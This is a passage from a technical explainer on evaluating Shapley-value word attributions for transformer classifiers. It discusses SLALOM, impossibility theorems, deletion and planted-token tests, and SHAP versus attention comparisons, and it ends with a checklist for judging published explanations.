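2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it, and they are good at finding hierarchical interactions.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, which takes no further model runs, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in both tasks.
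4. Refit those coefficients to the model's outputs if this improves predictions on held-out coalitions.

Unlike Witter and colleagues' tree-based estimator, ProxySPEX doesn't correct for what the trees miss, so any interaction they fail to learn is absent from the explanation.

For the sentiment and captioning models, Butler and colleagues needed about a tenth of SPEX's runs to reach the same $R^2$. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the larger captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than with LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak weights to zero. The gap widened with more runs, since a linear model stops improving once it has found the best weights.

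The budgets were $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ runs, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word text. That is practical for a small classifier but still takes a lot of compute for a large language model. Using sentences as the players reduces the number of runs, so a text of 64 sentences needs 768 at the lowest budget.

### Why attention doesn't add

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that a single score per token is unsuitable for transformers because of how attention works. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds them up:

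$$F(t_1,\dots,t_k)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(t_i).$$

Suppose a one-layer transformer without position codes reads "perfect", then "perfect perfect", then "perfect perfect perfect". All $k$ copies have the same query, key and content vector, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$. The attention step then computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac1k\,u=u,$$

the same vector for every $k$. The old vector that the layer adds to this is also the same, so the output doesn't change with the number of copies. In an additive model, the second copy has to change the output by $w_2(\text{perfect})$. The two can agree only if that weight is zero, and the same goes for every later position and every other token. No such transformer can therefore represent an additive model, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

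In a model with more layers, the first layer outputs the same vector for every copy, and that vector doesn't depend on $k$, so the argument applies again at each later layer. It also works for multiple attention heads and for decoders, where each token averages over itself and the tokens before it.

A trained BERT model with four layers behaved almost exactly like this. Its log odds were 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model that fits these numbers must give the second "perfect" a weight of zero, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", whereas BERT's log odds for that text were 0.0.

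### SLALOM: a value and an importance

Leemann and colleagues propose an explanation that averages in the same way as attention. Their *Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model*, SLALOM, gives each token a *value* $r_i$, which is its effect when it appears alone, and an *importance* $s_i$, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

$$F=\sum_i\alpha_i r_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

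In the BERT example, "perfect" has a value of 2.5 and "worst" has a value of −2.6. If the two words have equal importance, SLALOM predicts 2.5 for "perfect" repeated any number of times and $\tfrac12(2.5)+\tfrac12(-2.6)=-0.05$ for "worst perfect".

When two words differ in importance, their combined score is closer to the value of the more important one. Suppose "the" alone scores 1, "awful" alone scores −3, and "the awful" scores −2.2. Each word's value is its score alone, and the pair's score is a weighted average of the two values. If "awful" has weight $\alpha$, then $-3\alpha+1(1-\alpha)=-2.2$, so $\alpha=0.8$ and "awful" counts four times as much as "the". Its importance is therefore higher by $\ln4\approx1.39$.

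For $m$ different tokens, this calculation uses $2m-1$ runs to recover all the values and importances of a true SLALOM. It is numerically unstable on real models, so the researchers fit SLALOM to about 5,000 runs instead. The *SLALOM-eff* version runs the model on random pairs of tokens from the text, which is quick. *SLALOM-fidel* uses copies of the full text with up to five tokens deleted.

Leemann and colleagues tested the explanations by deleting up to ten random tokens and using each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP, which passes credit backwards through the network. SHAP and LIME did no better than LRP. However, SLALOM-fidel was fitted to texts much like the test texts, whereas KernelSHAP also has to fit texts with only a few words left.

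Its advantage disappeared when they tested only the ranking of the tokens. The table shows the AOPC for deleting the top-scored tokens, averaged over small versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the time for one explanation:

| Method | AOPC, IMDb | AOPC, Yelp | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.77 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.03 |
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.56 |
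| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.93 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |

SHAP matches or beats both versions here, though it takes longer. To get a single ranking from SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues multiply $r_i$ by $e^{s_i}$. They derive this from the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence, but that effect is $\alpha_i(r_i-F)$, and $F$ disappears only when the text's log odds are zero. For "the awful", their formula gives 1 and −12, while the correct one gives 0.64 and −0.64. Their formula therefore doesn't give the effect they set out to calculate, though it may well produce more useful rankings.

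SLALOM also has a major limitation for sentiment, because its weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest word values. In "not very good", the words individually score −1, 0 and 2, so SLALOM can't produce 3 for "very good" or −2 for "not good", whatever importances it uses. It can represent one word overruling another, but not reversing or strengthening it. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. SPEX and the interaction indices are better suited to negation, though they need more scores.

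### How far the proof reaches

The proof compares texts of different lengths, so it is most relevant when the analyst removes words by deleting them. Replacing words with a mask token keeps the length fixed, and a transformer can then be additive. Suppose a one-layer model attends equally to two words that contribute 3 and 1, and that an empty text scores 0. If the analyst deletes words, the first word alone scores 3 and the second alone scores 1. Both together score their average, 2, rather than their sum, 4, so the interaction is −2. If the analyst instead uses a mask token that contributes nothing, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, and there is no interaction.

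Real models aren't additive under masking either. Kang and colleagues replaced each removed word with a placeholder, which kept the length fixed, and LIME still left between 17% and 41% of the variation in model output on film reviews unexplained. This supports Leemann and colleagues' practical conclusion, but since the length didn't change, the cause must be something else, such as words that modify each other.

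The proof also leaves out position codes. Leemann and colleagues respond that a model would have to undo the averaging separately for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a feed-forward network could store. This rules out a lookup table, but a network might instead learn a general rule, for example by using BERT's classification token. With equal attention, that token gets a weight of $1/(k+1)$ in a text of $k$ words, which reveals the length. Dividing the averaged word scores by this weight gives the sum of the scores, and a feed-forward network can approximate that division over a limited range of lengths.

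The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Leemann and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with position codes, on artificial reviews whose log odds were a sum of word weights. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule, but the transformers gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated. Such repetition hardly ever occurred in the training data, and training used only 25,000 examples, so a longer run might have ended differently. On ordinary artificial reviews, SLALOM's advantage over a linear explanation varied by model. For a 12-layer BERT, SLALOM's mean squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.45 for the linear explanation. For a one-layer GPT-2, the errors were 0.17 and 0.20.

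Even if a transformer can't be additive, its Shapley values correctly divide one change in output among the words. They aren't meant to predict any other output. If a model outputs 2.5 for any number of "perfect"s and 0 for an empty text, then in a text of ten copies each gets 0.25, which correctly describes a model that doesn't count copies. Leemann and colleagues treat similar results as a failure of SHAP because the true weight in their data was 1.5 per copy, but the model never learned that weight. Their objection is fair only when someone uses the explanation to learn about the data, as a scientist might in drug discovery.

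Many people, though, read a word's score as a prediction of what removing the word would do. Removing "not", which scores −3.17, raises the log odds by 6, but a reader would naturally expect a rise of 3.17. Lundberg and Lee's additive formula encourages this reading because each word's term becomes zero when the word is absent.

An analyst can check whether one score per word is enough for a particular text. KernelSHAP has already run the model on many coalitions, so the check needs no new model runs. The analyst adds up the scores of the words in each coalition, plus the base value, and compares the total with the saved output. If the two are often far apart, the analyst can estimate the interactions among the few highest-scoring words. For each pair, the analyst draws a random number between 0 and $n-2$, keeps that many of the other words, and runs the model four times: with both words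 of the pair, with each one alone and with neither. Fifty such contexts take 200 runs, and their average estimates the Shapley interaction index. The individual results are also worth keeping. For "very" and "good" they would be a mixture of 1 and −1, which shows that the index of zero comes from two opposite effects and that a third word determines which one occurs.

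## Testing whether the scores are faithful to the model

The exact Shapley values for "not very good" satisfy all four axioms, but they don't show what removing a word would do. The axioms only relate the scores to a value function. They don't guarantee that this function captures the behaviour someone cares about, or that an average over coalitions is the quantity they need. Critics have built tiny models whose exact Shapley values look plainly wrong. These examples are worth working through before any experiment, because even a perfect estimator would return the same values.

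### What the axioms leave open

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions the additivity axiom. The other three axioms would also allow a much cruder rule that gives every null player zero and divides the total equally among the rest. Each word in "not very good" changes the output of some coalition, so each would score −1 under this rule. Only additivity excludes the rule, and the paper quotes a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". But additivity is useful in practice for language models, because it lets an analyst add up the scores for separate response tokens.

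Another of their examples is a model that multiplies two independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1. The expected output is zero unless both inputs are known, so each scores 1/2. Raising the second input by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1, and the scores don't show this difference. They do correctly show that the two inputs are equally necessary, since the output would be zero if either returned to its average.

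Their example of a duplicated feature is more troubling for text. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 only when the input reveals both a person's job and their sex, and the text contains "nurse", "she" and "her". Suppose also that the analyst uses a conditional game and that the two pronouns always occur together in the data, so either one reveals the other. If the pronouns form a single player, "nurse" and the pronouns get 1/2 each. If they are separate players, "nurse" gets 2/3 and each pronoun gets 1/6. The pronouns' combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither the model nor the text has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree.

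The opposite happened when a tokenizer split "quirky" in two and its share went up, because the model needed both pieces, whereas here either piece is enough. The problem comes from the choice of players, and the analyst can fix it by grouping the pronouns, but only after noticing that they are redundant. Frye and colleagues proposed another remedy, *asymmetric Shapley values*, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst claims to know about causes. It is often unclear what causal order the words of a sentence would have.

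### A score doesn't predict the effect of a change

Kumar and colleagues' simplest example has one input, $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, whose average output is 0. At $x=1$ the output is 2, so the input's Shapley value is 2. This is the model's maximum output, so any change to $x$ lowers it. Yet a large positive score for an above-average input suggests that raising the input further would increase the output.

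*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states this problem as a theorem. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method that is both *complete*, the paper's term for efficiency, and *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part of the model.

A one-word review illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose two models both have log odds of 0 for a mask token and 1 for "good". For "great", the first model has log odds of 2 and the second has −2. "Good" scores 1 in both models, but replacing it with "great" raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the score must predict the effect of this replacement in the same way for both models. If they predict an increase with probability $q$, they are right about the first model with probability $q$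 and about the second with probability $1-q$. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

In the theorem, the user tests a hypothesis about how the model behaves when one feature changes a little. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of accepting the hypothesis among models for which it is true, and *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of rejecting it among models for which it is false. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

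$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

for any test that uses only the scores. Random guessing reaches the same limit. The proof needs a baseline that includes values outside the small range of interest, and a class of models flexible enough that behaviour inside that range doesn't determine behaviour outside it. It also assumes continuous inputs, though they expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

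A worst case over all possible models might never arise in training, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. The changes covered 10% of a feature's range in each direction. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case, as did Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

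These tasks concern small changes, while SHAP compares an input with the whole training distribution, so the result is mostly evidence against using SHAP to study small changes. None of the datasets contained text, and readers of word scores usually want to know what removing a word would do, which is not a small change. The scores can mislead them about removal too. In the mask-token version of "The film was not good", "good" has a score of 0 because it adds 1.5 to the log odds without "not" and subtracts 1.5 with it. Someone using that score to check whether the model ignores "good" would wrongly conclude that it does.

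Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten features matters. Their estimate is high because it covers a search through a continuous range of values. Measuring the exact effect of removing one word from one text takes only two runs.

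### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have made the most persistent case against SHAP. Their smallest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
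| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. The first input determines the output here, because the output is 1 whenever that input is 1. The second input makes no difference unless the first changes. When all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only the first known, 1.25 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. Yet the Shapley value of the first input is $\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac12(-0.25)=0$, and that of the second is $\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0)=0.25$.

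Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, take their standard of comparison from logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set. In this example, the only such set contains just the first input, so the second is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four kinds of error, including relevant features that score zero and irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones. All four occur in this example.

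*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of inputs. It leaves open how common such functions are. *The Explanation Game* (2025) nevertheless claims that these findings cast doubt on the conclusions of thousands of papers that use SHAP. An existence proof doesn't support a claim that broad. It shows only that a feature with a score of zero may still be important.

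The critics now blame the value function, not the Shapley value. Changing the value function helps only if the new one is chosen carefully. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, the relevant input in the example scores 0.5 and the irrelevant one scores 1, so the irrelevant input still ranks first. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) criticizes earlier alternatives to SHAP's value function on similar grounds. Létoffé and colleagues base their value function on the logical definition instead. In a simple version of this approach, a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the relevant input a score of 1 and the irrelevant input a score of 0.

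For text, a guarantee over every possible input is far too strict. If we fix three words of a 20-word review and the model has a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about $10^{76}$ ways to fill the other 17 places, and some of them will surely change the label. If only the complete review guarantees the prediction, each of the 20 words scores 1/20, so the scores don't show which words matter more.

A weaker guarantee, covering only the removal of words, works better. In "not very good", every coalition that contains "not" has negative log odds, and no other coalition guarantees a negative label however many words are added. "Not" therefore scores 1 and the other two words score 0, which matches the intuition that "not" decides the label. The scores don't reflect that "very" lowers the log odds from −2 to −3, so this game suits someone who cares only about the label.

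### Sums and seeds

Some tests check only the calculation. The scores should add up to the change in output, and they should stay about the same when the estimator is rerun with a different random seed. Passing the first check means little, since permutation sampling and Partition SHAP force the total to be right. KernelSHAP with 200 runs often fails the second check on BERT.

A more demanding check is to replace the model with a function whose Shapley values are obvious. If the function returns 1 when the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, "not" should score 1 and every other word 0. Any other result points to a problem in the tokenizer, the masker or the estimator. A longer text also shows whether Partition SHAP ran out of function evaluations and spread the credit over a block of words.

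A ranking that is faithful to one model may also be wrong about a retrained version of it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. The proof uses the *Rashomon property*, the existence of several models that perform about equally well but rely on different features. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" usually occur together in the training reviews, and one training run produces a model that relies mainly on "superb" while another produces one that relies mainly on "excellent". A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two words tied.

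This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to learn about language or film reviews from the scores. It matters less to someone explaining a single deployed model. They need scores that stay stable when recalculated on that model, but they have no reason to expect the same scores after retraining.

### Why deletion tests favour their own mask

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency go further than numerical checks because they compare the scores with the model's behaviour on other inputs. But like the scores, they depend on a removal rule. Suppose masking "plot" lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.30 and masking "dull" lowers it by 0.10, while deleting "plot" lowers it by 0.10 and deleting "dull" lowers it by 0.30. An explanation based on masking will rank "plot" first, and one based on deletion will rank "dull" first. Each will do better on a test that uses its own removal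 rule, so these tests can't determine which rule is better.

When comprehensiveness is computed by removing only the top-ranked token, it measures the same change in output as that token's leave-one-out score. If both use the same mask and count only drops in the predicted class's probability, no explanation can score higher on this test than leave-one-out, even if the model is reacting mainly to the mask token.

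The number of removed tokens can also reverse the result. Suppose a classifier gives "superb, excellent film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Either adjective alone is worth 0.43, the second adds nothing, and "film" adds 0.02. The two methods then compare as follows:

| | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0.215 |
| "excellent" | 0 | 0.215 |
| "film" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
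| Drop after removing the top token | 0.02 | 0 |
| Drop after removing the top two | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The explanation that ranks "film" first scores better on the test with a cut-off of one token, but the one that ranks the adjectives highly scores much better with a cut-off of two. AOPC averages over cut-offs, which helps, but the average can hide a reversal like this one.

How a test treats negative scores also affects its results. Eggen and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores, then measure how far the predicted class's probability falls when the top tokens are masked. This puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because it can give a large negative score to a word that counts against that class, and masking that word raises the probability. The gradient-based methods they tested discard negative evidence, so they avoid this problem. SHAP still came close to the best method.

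A deletion test is more convincing if it uses a removal rule that none of the competing methods used. It also needs a random control. If masking five top-scored tokens lowers the probability by 0.30 and masking five random tokens lowers it by 0.25, most of the effect comes from damaging the text.

### Planting a token with a known effect

Deletion tests never reveal which words the model really used. A *planted-token test* does, because the researcher puts the answer there. It works as follows:

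1. Choose a token that never occurs in the dataset, such as "zorp".
2. Insert it into some of the training texts and give all of those texts the same label, whatever they are about.
3. Train the model on the altered texts together with ordinary ones.
4. Insert the token into new texts and check that the prediction follows it. If it doesn't, the model hasn't learned the rule and the test is worthless.
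5. Explain the predictions for these texts and record how often the planted token ranks first.

Bastings and colleagues set out a protocol of this kind in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022) and used it to test explanations of BERT and LSTM classifiers. They found that some popular configurations did badly even with the simplest planted rules, and advised repeating the test for each new task and model. Their protocol is sounder than TokenSHAP's test with inserted random words, because step 4 checks the planted token's effect instead of assuming it.

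However, this test can count against Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. Suppose "zorp" fixes the log odds at 3 whatever else is in the text, and "brilliant" alone has log odds of 4. The model's output for "zorp brilliant" is 3, and removing "brilliant" doesn't change it. But "brilliant" adds 4 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2. "Zorp" adds 3 when it is added first and subtracts 1 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1, and the planted token ranks second.

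This is a text version of Létoffé and colleagues' example. The word that decides the output loses credit to a word that would matter only if the deciding word were absent. The problem goes away if "zorp" forces the opposite label. With log odds fixed at −3, its Shapley value is −5, compared with 2 for "brilliant". A fair test should therefore plant both tokens that agree with the rest of the text and tokens that contradict it, and report the two results separately. If a method fails only on tokens that agree, exact Shapley values for a few short texts will show whether the failure comes from the estimator or the game.

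A planted rule is also much simpler than most of what a language model learns. The researcher can make the test harder with a rule in which two tokens have an effect only when both are present. Exact Shapley values divide that effect equally between them, and an estimator should rank both tokens highest. Even then, success shows only that the method can find a strong, concentrated signal, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review may be spread over 20 words.

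### SHAP against attention, gradients and relevance propagation

Comparative studies mostly use deletion tests, so their results inherit the weaknesses of those tests. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, compared SHAP with attention weights on four classifiers from the BERT family. They fine-tuned each on IMDb film reviews and separately on tweets labelled for hate speech. For 200 test texts per dataset, they masked the top one, three or five tokens and measured the average change in the model's confidence, in percent:

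| Model | IMDb, 1 token: SHAP | IMDb, 1 token: attention | IMDb, 5 tokens: SHAP | IMDb, 5 tokens: attention | Tweets, 5 tokens: SHAP | Tweets, 5 tokens: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 18.4 | 11.3 | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 21.3 | 13.2 | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 16.9 | 10.8 | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 22.8 | 14.1 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

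SHAP did better than attention in all 24 comparisons, and with five tokens its effect was about one and a half times as large. The direction agrees with Eggen and colleagues' finding that SHAP outperforms raw attention on BERT. It is also expected because the attention scores came only from the last layer. By that layer, each token's vector contains information from the rest of the text, so attention to the vector at a word's position is not the same as attention to the word.

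The size of the gap is less certain because the SHAP library's masker and the test both used the mask token, which favours SHAP, and there was no random control. The control is particularly necessary here because the IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, and a change of 17 to 23 points from masking just one token is surprisingly large. Greater sensitivity to masks could also explain the pattern in the table that Firmawan and Darnoto read as evidence that DeBERTa has the most faithful explanations.

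The tweet results have a more basic problem. Only 5.8% of the tweets contain hate speech, so a classifier that never predicted it would be 94.2% accurate. DeBERTa, the best of the four models, was 91.3% accurate. With that accuracy and class balance, the macro F1 score (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) could not exceed about 76%, but Firmawan and Darnoto report 89.8%. Either the test set had a different class balance or some of the figures are wrong.

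Firmawan and Darnoto then applied both methods to 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", to see whether the rankings were consistent across the two domains. Rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.64 for SHAP and between 0.36 and 0.47 for attention. It isn't clear which rankings were compared. They define the measure as the correlation between SHAP's ranking and attention's ranking, which would give one number per model, but they report one for each method. If they compared the sentiment model with the hate speech model, high agreement would not count in a method's favor, because the two models do different jobs and may well rely on different words.

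SHAP's record against gradients and relevance propagation is mixed. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient-based explanations did best overall across tasks and model types. On Yelp reviews, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later found that PartialLRP clearly beat KernelSHAP, while Leemann and colleagues found that SHAP beat another version of relevance propagation. These two studies used different models and different ways of estimating and testing the scores, so neither result refutes the other. Changing the metric alone can also reverse a ranking. On IMDb, Eggen and colleagues' best gradient-weighted method beat SHAP for comprehensiveness but lost to it for sufficiency.

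Relevance propagation's clear advantage is speed, and in Leemann and colleagues' tests it almost matched SHAP on IMDb. That is a strong reason to try it or a gradient method first when looking for a few important words in thousands of texts. But the resulting scores are not Shapley values of the model's output under a stated removal rule, so an analyst who needs those has to run the model on coalitions.

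### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

People tend to trust an explanation that highlights the words they would have chosen themselves. Such an explanation is *plausible*, but plausibility can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a sentiment model has learned that reviews mentioning "Spielberg" are usually positive. A faithful explanation gives the name a high score, which may look like a mistake to a reader. An explanation that highlights "moving" and "beautifully" looks better but hides the fault in the model.

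In Firmawan and Darnoto's example explanations for a negative film review, SHAP highlighted "poorly written" and "unsatisfying", while attention highlighted "movie" and "was". They treat this as support for SHAP's faithfulness, but it shows only that SHAP's choices make more sense to a reader. The TransSHAP survey also measured what readers liked.

Plausibility also depends on what people expect an explanation to do. Kumar and colleagues describe beetles whose wings grow longer at a certain temperature if they carry either of two mutations. When asked why one beetle has longer wings than a beetle whose wings would not change, people prefer to name the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If the beetle carries both mutations, the Shapley value of the temperature is 2/3 and that of each mutation is 1/6. The temperature ranks first, which matches people's choice, but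 the mutations they would leave out still get a third of the credit.

Studies of users give little reason to think that SHAP scores lead to better decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite several:

- Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists using the SHAP library. Many misunderstood what the scores represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.
- Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.
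- Passi and Jackson watched a company's managers accept a model because its most important features matched their intuition. When some features looked odd, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math".

None of these studies tested word scores for a transformer. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) comes closer, because it measured whether explanations helped people predict the outputs of text and tabular classifiers. It found clear benefits in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data. The closest to a successful correction on text is Kang and colleagues' trolley puzzle, where deleting a sentence that SPEX had marked as harmful made a model more accurate. That explanation used interactions, and the researchers made the change themselves.

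A direct test of SHAP would be easy to run. One group of people sees a review, the model's prediction and the word scores, while another sees only the review and the prediction. Both groups then estimate the probability the model would give if a certain word were removed. If the first group does no better than the second on texts like "not very good", the scores haven't helped them understand the model, however reasonable they look.

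### A checklist for a published explanation

1. **The model.** Does it beat a classifier that always picks the most common class? If not, its explanations are hardly worth studying.
2. **The game.** Look for the players, the output scale, the removal rule and the base value. If one is missing, nobody can reproduce the scores or work out what they measure.
3. **The calculation.** Look for the number of model runs and the agreement between seeds. With Partition SHAP, also check how many tokens shared a block.
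4. **The deletion test.** It should include random removals, more than one cut-off and a removal rule that the explanation method didn't use. Check whether a rise in confidence counts the same as a fall.
5. **The known answer.** A planted token should rank near the top when it contradicts the text. If it agrees with the text, exact Shapley values may rank it lower, so compare the estimates with those.
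6. **The competitors.** Leave-one-out and a gradient method need little computation and belong in every comparison. A victory over raw attention alone is weak evidence.
7. **The examples.** Find out who chose them and whether any show the model relying on something unexpected. A page of sensible-looking highlights is evidence of plausibility only.
8. **The conclusion.** If the claim is that the model ignores a word, or that removing it would change the label, the paper should report what happened when someone removed the word.
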